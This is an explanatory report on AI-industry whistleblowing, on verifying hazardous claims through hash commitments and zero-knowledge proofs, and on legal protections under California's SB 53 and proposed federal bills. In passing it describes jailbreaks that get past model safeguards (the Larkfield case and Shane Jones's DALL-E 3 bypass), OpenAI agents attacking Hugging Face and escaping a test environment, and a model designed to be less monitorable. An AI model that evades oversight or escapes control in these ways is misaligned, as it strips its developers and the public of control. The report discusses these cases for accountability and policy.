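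By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's public ledger held 7,349 hashes (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how to check a hash and lists what goes into each hidden document. The list doesn't include a random number. Leaving it out probably matters little for a long technical report, which nobody could guess word for word, but it would be a mistake for a short memo, which is easier to guess.

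The ledger's dates are weaker evidence than they look, because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company calculated or first listed the hash. A reader who wants to be sure of a date needs a copy of the page that someone else saved at the time.

A person could also commit to a hundred predictions and later reveal only the ones that came true. Anthropic never removes a hash from its ledger, so readers can at least count those it has not revealed. But if the company withdraws an entry before revealing it, readers see only the hash, the date and the fact that it was withdrawn.

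Commitments are also of little use if nobody reveals the documents. About three weeks after the ledger opened, Garrity found ten entries that were still hidden after Anthropic's 90-day deadline (*Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*). Garrity also thought the company's policy was inconsistent about when the deadline applied. By November, Anthropic had published details of dozens more flaws.

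The best evidence that the flaws are real comes from people who have seen the reports. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings by November and confirmed 94 per cent of them, and developers had patched 629 of the flaws reported to them.

A lone insider can make a cryptographic commitment with free software, and the commitment may be most useful when combined with managed access. If an expert reads the full document and confirms that it matches the published hash, the insider can't later substitute a different version. The insider can also commit to each section separately, using a different random number for each, and then reveal only the harmless ones.

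### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that some kinds of claims about hidden information are true. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) defines such a proof as a way to convince someone of a statement without revealing anything except that it is true.

The security firm Trail of Bits gives a simple example in *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026). A program adds two secret numbers and returns 5. A proof can convince anyone that the program ran correctly and returned 5 without revealing whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. Software turns each step of the program into equations, and the proof shows that the person who made it knows values that satisfy them all. If the system is sound, a cheater can't make a valid proof of a false statement.

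A researcher can replace the adding program with one that runs a piece of software on a secret input and checks whether the software leaks a password. A valid proof then shows that a working attack exists without revealing it. *Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) describes a dilemma that this would help with. Publishing a flaw endangers users, but a manufacturer may ignore a flaw that is reported only to it.

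Cuéllar and colleagues built a system called Cheesecloth and tried it on three flaws that developers had fixed years earlier. Proving the flaw in a small image converter took less than four minutes, and proving the one in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, took about 82 minutes. The hardest to prove was Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL that let attackers read passwords and keys from a server's memory. That took nearly 37 hours on a powerful server, and the two sides had to exchange 460 gigabytes of data. The proof revealed roughly how many steps the attack needed, but not which part of OpenSSL was faulty.

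This kind of proof also suits blockchains. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) explains how someone could prove that a series of transactions would drain an account without revealing the transactions. They would instead reveal the state of the system before and after.

In March 2026, Google used a zero-knowledge proof for a discovery about elliptic-curve cryptography. Bitcoin and much of the internet rely on this cryptography, which a large enough quantum computer could break. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimated that such an attack would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, which was nearly 20 times fewer than earlier estimates. The researchers had designed the quantum circuits, or sequences of operations, for the attack, but did not publish them.

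An announcement without evidence might have looked like an attempt to frighten cryptocurrency owners. Babbush and Neven (2026) explain in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that unsupported estimates can themselves damage confidence in a currency. After consulting the US government, Google published a proof about point addition, the step in the attack that requires the most computing resources.

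The proof covers a program that takes the secret circuit, tests it on 9,024 inputs and counts the operations and qubits it uses. The program derives the test inputs from the circuit itself, so the researchers could not just choose easy ones. If the circuit gave wrong answers for more than 1 per cent of inputs, its chance of passing every test would be at most 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or about 1 in 2¹³⁰. The full attack repeats the step that the circuit performs 28 times, so other researchers can calculate the total resources it needs from published formulas. The proof does not show that anyone can build the quantum computer, and the estimate of 500,000 qubits rests on assumptions about its hardware.

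Two weeks later, Trail of Bits forged a proof that seemed to beat Google's. Keegan Ryan, a researcher there, had found mistakes in the program that tested the circuit. One let him disguise the most demanding type of operation so that the program did not count it. Google's software accepted his false proof, which put the number of these operations at zero, compared with more than two million in Google's proof. Google fixed the mistakes, which did not affect its scientific claims.

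Zero-knowledge proofs therefore still require trust in the people who write and check the software. Ryan found the mistakes only because Google had published its testing program. If Google had kept the program secret too, outsiders would have had much less reason to believe the result.

The method did not stay secret for long. On 1 June Craig Gidney, one of the Google researchers, reported in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, had designed circuits that needed similar resources. Schrottenloher had worked out the key ideas from papers that Gidney's team had already published, including one on a different problem that used the same multiplication trick.

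Gidney now thinks the team should have published the circuits. A proof draws attention to a problem and shows other researchers that a solution exists, which may be the hardest thing to find out. It also reveals to criminals whom they could threaten for the answer. He considers the benefits negligible. That judgment seems too harsh when defenders need only a few weeks, but his reasons are a good argument against relying on such a proof to keep a method secret for years.

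The greater limitation for AI evidence is that a computer must be able to check the claim. A computer can check whether an attack on a program works, but it can't reliably decide whether instructions for making a pathogen would work in a laboratory. Proving that a particular model wrote the instructions would also require the model's weights, which usually only its developer has. A skilled insider might be able to prove a claim about a small software flaw without the developer's help, but most proofs about AI models would require it.

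### The encryption warnings of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, the NSA and two other US agencies said that AI companies had told them about "recent discoveries" affecting the security of some encryption in current use, but they gave almost no details. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, the agencies added that the discoveries did not pose an immediate and widespread threat. The NSA still urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

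Many people initially linked this to research Anthropic had published two days earlier, which described a theoretical quantum attack on some of the newer encryption. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had already said that Anthropic's work did not threaten that encryption (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*). On 3 December, its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the undisclosed discovery was separate, new and valid. He would not name the algorithms or say whether the attack needed a quantum computer (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

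The public has only the agencies' word for this. The British confirmation adds some weight, but the NCSC learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, so it is unclear how independent its judgment was. The NCSC is also part of GCHQ, and since Snowden's files showed GCHQ and the NSA getting around encryption, some people may question their motives for recommending a change.

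The lack of detail also makes it hard to judge how serious the problem is. The NSA called it a "significant threat", according to The Korea Herald's *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026). The British prime minister's office agreed but said the danger was neither imminent nor pervasive, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026). Outsiders can't tell whether these statements are consistent, though they may be if, for instance, the attack is real but takes a lot of resources to carry out.

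Even so, the warning was useful because defenders can act on it without knowing the method. Security agencies were already recommending the newer encryption, and large technology companies joined the call to adopt it, as TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries* (2026) reports. But an organisation that can't replace everything at once doesn't know which systems to replace first.

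Attackers also learn from the warning that there is something to find, and capable AI models can help them look for it. The NSA told operators in its guidance to remove several encryption methods, but the government had not approved those methods anyway, so the list may have nothing to do with the discoveries.

The companies could offer better evidence without explaining the attack. If they can already break an encryption method in practice, an outside cryptographer could encrypt some test messages and ask the companies to decrypt them. If the discovery only reduces the computing power an attack would need, a zero-knowledge proof like Google's might work. Both approaches would reveal which algorithm is at risk, though, and the agencies may not want to disclose that until people have replaced it.

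### Proving the claims in the Larkfield file

Larkfield's employee could use documents that are fairly safe to publish to show that managers broke the company's promise. Techniques for proving the capability without revealing the method are useful if Larkfield denies that the model was dangerous, because the best evidence of the danger is in the transcript, the elicitation method and the training note.

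Managed access is the best choice for the transcript. Two or three biologists with no ties to Larkfield could read it in full and publish their view of how accurate and useful the instructions are. The employee could publish a hash of the transcript beforehand to show that the experts saw the original version. The employee should not promise to reveal the whole transcript later, because the instructions may never become safe to publish. A substitute task, such as planning an equally difficult experiment with a harmless microbe, would show some of the model's skill, but it would not show that the model helps with weapons.

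The elicitation method is better suited to timed disclosure. The employee could report it privately to Larkfield and announce only that the model's safeguards have a serious weakness and when more will be published. Before that date, an independent tester could choose a question that the model normally refuses but whose answer is harmless, then watch the employee get the model to answer it, with the prompt hidden from the tester. This would show that the method gets past at least one refusal, though perhaps not the ones that protect against biological weapons. If the method also works on models that people have already downloaded, no deadline will make it safe to publish.

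The training note is the hardest to prove safely. A commitment could later show that Larkfield's employee knew about the change by a certain date, but revealing the note would also reveal the change, so this would be reasonable only after someone else had published the same technique. Specialists could test the claim by training two small models, one with the change and one without, and reporting the difference in their scores. However, a small model may not respond the way Larkfield's does, and repeating the experiment at full size would take the company's data and a lot of computing power.

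Even a successful test of the training change could cause harm by encouraging rivals to look for that change. The specialists could reduce this risk by confirming only that a deliberate change made the model more dangerous, without disclosing the size of the effect or the cost.

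## What have AI company insiders disclosed so far?

Larkfield's employee is invented. Real insiders have worked with simpler material, disclosing research slides, policy documents, letters and their own recollections. Nobody in the cases below published model weights or instructions for a weapon. The more common problem has been that outsiders had too little evidence to judge the warning.

### Frances Haugen and Facebook

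Frances Haugen, a product manager who worked on misinformation at Facebook, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents before she left in 2021. She claimed that the company knew from its own research that its products harmed people, and that it had misled investors and the public about this.

Haugen gave documents to The Wall Street Journal, which began publishing stories based on them that September. She also filed complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. Her lawyers gave Congress redacted copies, which a group of news organisations obtained and used for their own stories in October. The redactions seem to have covered mainly personal details such as employees' names, which readers did not need. When the news site Gizmodo later began publishing the documents themselves, it asked outside academics to help check them for privacy risks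 and other dangers.

One slide became famous for its claim that Instagram, which Facebook owned, made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems. It published two sets of slides with its own annotations, which let readers compare its interpretation with the newspaper's. By the time Haugen testified to the Senate in October, Facebook had paused its plans for a children's version of Instagram.

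### Shane Jones and Microsoft's image generator

In December 2023 Shane Jones, a software engineering manager at Microsoft, told the company he had found a way past the safeguards of DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model behind Microsoft's public image generator, later called Copilot Designer. Microsoft told him to report the flaw to OpenAI. He then posted an open letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI to withdraw the model, but deleted it after Microsoft's lawyers told him to.

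In January 2024 Jones wrote to members of Congress and the attorney general of Washington state, and in March to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board. His letters described the bypass only in general terms. Microsoft and OpenAI said his technique did not get past their safety systems, and the public could not tell who was right.

He also said that the tool produced violent and sexual images even when users had not asked for them, a claim that was easier to check. CNBC ran some of his prompts, got similar images and published several of the prompts, which were ordinary phrases. Microsoft blocked some of them within days. Publishing the prompts showed readers how to make disturbing images, but Microsoft could fix that on its own servers.

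### Leopold Aschenbrenner's document

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its team for controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The Information reported that the company had accused him of leaking. Two months later, he gave his account in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

Aschenbrenner said that the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need in the future. After checking it for sensitive material and removing a reference to a future computing cluster, he had sent it to three outside researchers for comments, which he described as normal practice at the time. By his account, when he asked what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) by 2027 or 2028.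 He did not think this was secret, since senior staff had talked publicly about similar dates.

He also said OpenAI had told him that a major reason for his dismissal was a different document, a memo to board members arguing that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important technical secrets. OpenAI told The New York Times that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure, and that it disagreed with his description of its security.

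A planning date might interest a competitor or embarrass a company, but would not help anyone build a weapon. If Aschenbrenner's account is complete, the dispute was about confidentiality, not hazardous information. However, most of the details, including the description of OpenAI's objection, come from him, and outsiders can't compare the version he sent with the original.

### The 2024 letter and its missing specifics

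The thirteen signers of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* asked AI companies in June 2024 to commit to four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish critics by withholding money they have already earned.
2. It will set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise such concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
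3. It will let employees raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Under the letter's fourth principle, employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and try the anonymous process first. The signers wanted employees to remain free to go to the public until an adequate process existed.

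None of the principles mentions information that could help someone cause harm. The third protects trade secrets and the fourth discourages needless breaches of confidence, but neither would necessarily cover a recipe for a pathogen. The recipe might not be a trade secret, and disclosing it might not be needless if the employee wanted to prove what a model could do. The signers may have thought it too obvious to write down that such information should be withheld, but an employee who followed the letter exactly would get little help deciding what to cut from a dangerous transcript.

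The letter also described no particular incident or model. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* presented it as part of a familiar cycle in which a company gives a safety team priority, then loses interest as commercial pressure grows, until some of the team's members speak out. The article included Haugen among its earlier examples, although she had brought documents.

The signers had explained in the letter that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns to anyone except the companies that might be ignoring them. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, and four of those still worked at OpenAI, where a detailed story might have identified them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who signed by name, had refused to sign the company's exit agreement, although he expected to lose equity he had already earned.

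This explains the lack of detail, but it doesn't give readers reason to think the undisclosed facts are alarming. The signers were also asking for a rule, which they could do without each knowing of a scandal. Neel Nanda, the only current employee to sign by name, wrote that he had nothing he wanted to warn about at his present or former employers.

Kokotajlo went further, telling The New York Times he had heard that Microsoft tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 model in India without first getting approval from a safety board that the two companies shared. Microsoft denied this and later confirmed it. His claim was specific enough for journalists to put to Microsoft, and it contained nothing that would help an attacker. Other signers may have known things that they could not describe so safely, or may have been less willing to risk a lawsuit.

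OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) adds that the company pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its Safety and Security Committee. Neither was the independent outlet the signers had asked for. Senator Schatz's office later asked in a letter whether OpenAI itself followed the strict anti-retaliation rules it imposed on its suppliers.

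OpenAI had partly met the letter's first principle before the letter appeared. In May 2024 Vox published a few pages of legal documents showing that OpenAI could take back departing employees' equity if they refused to sign agreements that included a ban on criticising the company. The disclosure led OpenAI to say within days that it would not enforce those terms, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, apologised.

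### Meta's rules for chatbots

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company considered acceptable for its chatbots to say. The rules allowed a chatbot to have romantic or sensual conversations with a child. They also allowed it to produce false medical information and, in some circumstances, arguments that demeaned people because of their race. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules.

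Reuters did not say who provided the document, and it published selected passages. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them. The company said those passages were mistakes and inconsistent with its policies. A senator opened an investigation the next day, and 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies about protecting children later that month.

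Meta's chatbot rules showed that people at the company had considered such disturbing conversations and approved them. A transcript of one conversation could not have shown this, because it could have been the result of a malfunction or a persistent user. The rules did not show how often the chatbots had these conversations. That would have required usage records, which would have raised a serious privacy problem. Readers could understand the story without a jailbreak or a description of the model.

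### Two warnings in September 2026

The anonymous source for The Information's report on OpenAI's Astra model made a technical claim but apparently provided no test results. Officials could still question OpenAI about the claim. On 9 September, eight days after the report, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI how it had assessed the effect of "recurrent depth" on oversight of its agents, and why it had released a model that it knew to be less monitorable.

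Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years in research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and published a warning on X. He said that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and a senior colleague publicly agreed (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, *'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026). Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that his posts reached 100 million people.

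Coxon's statement was about what his colleagues believed, so a colleague could back it up without producing any documents. It is good evidence that some well-informed people are frightened but much weaker evidence that they are right, and a regulator couldn't tell from it which model to examine.

BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reports that American lawmakers called for new rules after he spoke. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the posts with getting three senators who had disagreed about AI to support the same legislation. That probably overstates the posts' influence, since OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face only two months earlier and Congress was already worried. But a warning without documents can get attention, at least when the public has recent incidents in mind.

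### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The company did not name the organisation.

All three worked on safety. Korbak studied how to monitor models through their written reasoning and was METR's technical contact at OpenAI during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni also worked on that investigation and on getting AI companies to agree to keep their models monitorable. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

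OpenAI said at first that the employees it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. That could mean anything from a rough diagram of its computer systems to details an intruder could exploit. It could also be information an investigator would need to understand how agents had escaped from a test environment. Congressman Greg Casar said the company appeared to be firing whistleblowers, but a lawyer quoted by Nolan doubted that the law would protect them as whistleblowers.

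The three said nothing publicly for a week. On 8 October they published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny that they ever dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required, and give a separate explanation for each of them.

They write that Korbak had tried to follow the existing rules during an unprecedented investigation, while the company was still developing its policies. He said on X that OpenAI had told him verbally, but not in writing, that the reason for his firing was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

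Balesni had been discussing commitments on monitorability with people outside the company. The letter says he coordinated this with board members and top executives, checked with his managers, and "took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them". It does not say what the materials were, who received them or what he removed.

Wang said OpenAI told her the reason was that she had opened an executive's e-mail. According to the letter, the company had given her access to the account for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and the executive's messages appeared unlabeled in her own inbox. When she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

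In the letter, all three also deny being the source for the Astra report. They say they had no motive, because the article undermined their own attempt to get companies to agree on limits to designs that are hard to monitor. They also mention a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

OpenAI replied on 9 October. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) adds that the company described a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed. OpenAI also praised their willingness to challenge ideas. It told Forlini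 that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face attack.

The two accounts may overlap more than they appear to. Korbak could have talked to METR as part of his job and still sent it something he wasn't allowed to share. Balesni could have removed everything he considered sensitive but left in something the company considered sensitive. The company could also be using minor breaches as a pretext. Balesni alleges something close to this when he says they were fired for putting safety before OpenAI's near-term interests.

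The public doesn't know what the three shared, which policies they allegedly broke or whether any of the material was hazardous. OpenAI has consistently called the information "sensitive", which could mean hazardous or merely confidential. If the material described weaknesses in its systems, the company has a reason to withhold the details, but it could still say what kind of information was shared.

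The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors less access. OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. The dismissals probably made other employees more cautious, whether or not they were justified. Wang said the message to remaining employees was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next.

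### Who chose, and what outsiders could check

| Case | Who decided what to leave out | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Haugen | Her lawyers, then newsrooms | Research slides and other internal documents |
| Jones | Jones, then CNBC | The image generator, but not the bypass |
| Aschenbrenner | Aschenbrenner | Only the two sides' statements |
| 2024 letter | The signers | Nothing about a particular model |
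| Meta's rules | Reuters | Published passages, which Meta confirmed |
| Astra report | The source and The Information | OpenAI's test results, after the release |
| Coxon | Coxon | A colleague's agreement |
| OpenAI dismissals | Balesni, for his own materials | Only the two sides' statements |

Companies made specific changes most quickly when outsiders had a genuine document or could test the product. Meta deleted passages, OpenAI dropped a contract term and Microsoft blocked prompts. Each fix also required little of the company. More general warnings led to statements, hearings and questions from senators, which may matter more in the long run but are harder to trace to any one disclosure.

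These cases are a poor guide to what happens when the evidence itself is dangerous, because they all reached the public, and journalists can publish safe material more easily. An employee with a transcript containing accurate information about a pathogen may have reported it internally, given it to a government or kept quiet, and the public would not know. No AI insider's disclosure is known to have caused a catastrophe, but that is little evidence of how well insiders would handle such a transcript.

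The two disputes over sharing material with outside researchers are more informative. Aschenbrenner and Balesni each removed what he thought was sensitive before sending material to specialists, a much smaller audience than Haugen's. OpenAI fired both, though it denies that their safety concerns were the reason. Korbak and colleagues asked the company to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, so that nobody has to guess what is allowed.

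## Who may lawfully receive sensitive AI evidence, and can they handle it?

Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to spell out how its employees may work with outside safety groups. American law doesn't supply such a rule. US whistleblower laws mostly protect reports to managers and government officials. They specify who may receive a warning and which dangers qualify, but hardly cover hazardous detail. An insider may therefore be free to give a dangerous transcript to an office that can't store it safely, yet have no protection for showing it to specialists who could judge it.

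### California's rules

California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Its new whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of "critical safety incidents", such as a model escaping control and killing someone. A safety tester would qualify, but an engineer who happened to see the test results might not.

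Early drafts of California's AI safety law also extended whistleblower protections to contractors and board members. San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* reports that the final amendment removed both groups, although contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry. David Relman, whom an AI company hired to test its chatbot, would probably not be protected if he worked as a contractor.

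The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows either a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk" or a breach of SB 53's rules for companies. FindLaw gives the definition of catastrophic risk. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of three ways:

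- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes risks from information that people can already find, in much the same form, outside an AI model. An employee with a dangerous transcript would have to wonder whether some website contains the same instructions. This exclusion could also rule out attention hazards, such as a model picking the best method out of the public literature.

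It may be easier to show that the company broke the rules. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it. If Larkfield, the company in the invented case file, were that large and had put its promise about biological weapons in its framework, releasing the model would break the law. The employee could show the violation with the e-mail, the overall score and the assessors' conclusions. An older California statute also protects employees outside the safety team who report such a violation to the government or within the company.

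SB 53 protects reports to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. It does not list outside evaluators or journalists.

### Trade secrets

Much of what an insider knows is also a trade secret, and disclosing one wrongfully can lead to a lawsuit or prosecution. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains the main exception, which Congress created in 2016. People are immune from liability for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, if they do so "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law".

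The trade-secret immunity doesn't limit how much material they may disclose or how hazardous it may be, though it doesn't excuse breaking into a computer to get it. The immunity requires a suspected violation of law, so an employee who reports a catastrophic danger that involves no suspected violation might have only SB 53's protection against retaliation. Both protections are most likely to apply when a company has broken its own published framework.

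Trade-secret law may not cover some of the most hazardous material. If a model used published papers to assemble instructions for making a pathogen, those instructions might have no commercial value to the model's developer. In that case they would not be a trade secret, and trade-secret law would give no reason to withhold them from anyone.

### Managers and boards

Reporting to a manager or the board adds the least risk because the evidence stays inside the company. Under SB 53, large developers must give covered employees an anonymous way to report dangers internally. According to FindLaw, the developers must share these reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone a report accuses. Larkfield released its model nine days after the alarming test, so a quarterly summary could easily have reached its directors too late.

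OpenAI (2026) published its Raising Concerns Policy in January. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that advises AI employees, noted that the policy treats AI safety concerns as a separate category. Subject experts and senior leaders review these concerns, and a board committee may too. But AIWI found it unclear whether the experts come from inside or outside the company.

Directors can ask the company's own scientists, who probably already have secure computers, to explain a transcript. But those scientists may work for the manager whom the report accuses, so their explanation may not be independent. The board can ask why a release went ahead without seeing an elicitation method. Posting such a method in a company chat channel that hundreds of people can read would spread it needlessly, and SB 53's list of recipients doesn't include the whole staff.

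### Regulators

In California, the public can't use the state's public-records law to obtain reports that employees have made to the government. The Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services may forward a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. From 2027 the Attorney General will publish an annual summary of these reports that leaves out anything that would compromise those interests.

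SB 53 also requires the Office of Emergency Services to let only staff who need to know see companies' reports on the internal use of their models. It has no equivalent requirement for employees' reports. It also doesn't require the Attorney General to have biologists, or to have computers fit to store a recipe for a pathogen. A state lawyer could easily understand the Larkfield e-mail but would have to send the transcript to someone else, and the law doesn't specify whom.

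LawAI recommends a formal federal channel for these reports, ideally run by an agency that already handles sensitive information about AI security. This would ease some of the companies' worries about trade secrets and make insiders more confident that their reports will reach somebody competent. The federal government has offices that can handle dangerous technical secrets, including the NSA, which AI companies told about their encryption discoveries. But SB 53 protects reports to "a federal authority" and doesn't specify which one, so an insider might pick an office with no relevant experience.

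The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would create the first federal protections written for employees of AI companies. Bullock and Arnold explain in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025) that it would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company had broken no law and the employee did not foresee 50 casualties. It would also cover reports of security weaknesses that could let outsiders steal a model's weights. However, it would still protect only reports made to government officials or people inside the company.

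Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It was referred to the Senate committee on health, education, labour and pensions, which is the last action listed in wtfvote.us' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chairman to support the bill, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, this time including contractors. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They also mention a draft Great American AI Act with its own protections. All of these were still proposals when they wrote in August.

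Three broader bills could create a recipient better equipped to handle such evidence. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and, where necessary, block them. None had become law by 4 December. A regulator that ran its own evaluations would probably have staff able to judge a test report and computers secure enough to hold one. None of the bills would override stronger state laws, so California could keep its own protections.

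In Europe, the obvious recipient for evidence about a general-purpose model is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. Its online reporting tool, opened in November 2025, accepts anonymous reports and lets staff ask follow-up questions. Because the office has to assess these models, it is a more natural recipient for technical evidence than a general prosecutor's office.

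### Legislators

A member of Congress might count as a "federal authority" under SB 53, but the law doesn't define the term. The trade-secret immunity covers disclosures to government officials only if the insider makes them in confidence, and politicians don't always keep such disclosures confidential. Documents from Daniel Ellsberg and Frances Haugen reached journalists through Congress.

Some committees can keep secrets. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee held Ellsberg's negotiating volumes for more than a year without leaking them to the press. An ordinary congressional office has much less experience with secrets, and its staff are unlikely to include a virologist. Legislators are better at judging conduct, and they can question executives in public, as Senator Blumenthal's office did about Astra. To do that, they need the e-mails and dates far more than the transcript. If a report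 goes to California's Attorney General first, officials can remove the hazardous parts before forwarding it to the state legislature.

### Lawyers

Lawyers are the only private outsiders listed as recipients in the trade-secret immunity. An insider can show a lawyer a trade secret in confidence to report a suspected crime, and the lawyer can pass it on to the government. AIWI directs AI employees to lawyers who work for free, and says employees don't need to be in a crisis to ask for help.

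Lawyers have a duty to keep clients' secrets, but a small firm's e-mail system may not be secure enough for instructions to make a pathogen. The lawyer usually doesn't need those instructions, and can advise on whether SB 53 protects a report knowing only that the transcript exists, what kind of weapon it concerns and what the assessors thought of it. A lawyer who can't follow the science may also miss hazardous detail when redacting documents, so an expert should check the result before it goes to anyone else.

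### Outside evaluators

Organisations such as METR are often the best judges of evidence about AI systems, though they may need biologists to help assess a transcript about a pathogen. They don't have to store hazardous material if they can examine it on the AI company's computers. But an insider who contacts them without the company's approval generally has no whistleblower protection.

*Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* sorts recipients into three levels: the employer, a government body, and the public, which includes anyone outside the first two. Under this scheme, sending a redacted memo to three specialists is a public disclosure, just like sending it to a newspaper, even though the newspaper disclosure could be far more hazardous.

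After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at LawAI, said that the law protects California whistleblowers from being fired when they report internally or to the government, but not when they go to the press or other private outsiders. He knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside AI safety organisations, and Nolan quotes him as saying that, in his opinion, such disclosures "probably shouldn't be" protected. He had no firm opinion on the firings because he didn't know what the three had shared or with whom, but he added that a lack of legal protection did not make the firings right.

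Bullock gave no reasons in that statement, but his earlier article with Arnold suggests one. They warned that if a law protected too many disclosures, disgruntled employees could give technical secrets to competitors without legal consequences. LawAI adds that a company could then get a rival's weights by hiring someone who had access to them. It also warns that protecting public disclosure of dangerous capabilities could help criminals or foreign powers reproduce them.

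*Whistleblower Protection Should Follow the Warning* (Politics and Rights Review, 2026) takes the opposing view, arguing that the law should protect "the warning, not the channel", whoever hears it. It objects that US law punishes workers who choose the wrong audience. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, contrasts OpenAI's promises with its actions. On 12 September Sam Altman called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators access like an employee's. Later that month OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that committed companies to working with an outside auditor or evaluator. The dismissals came two days later. Balesni says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

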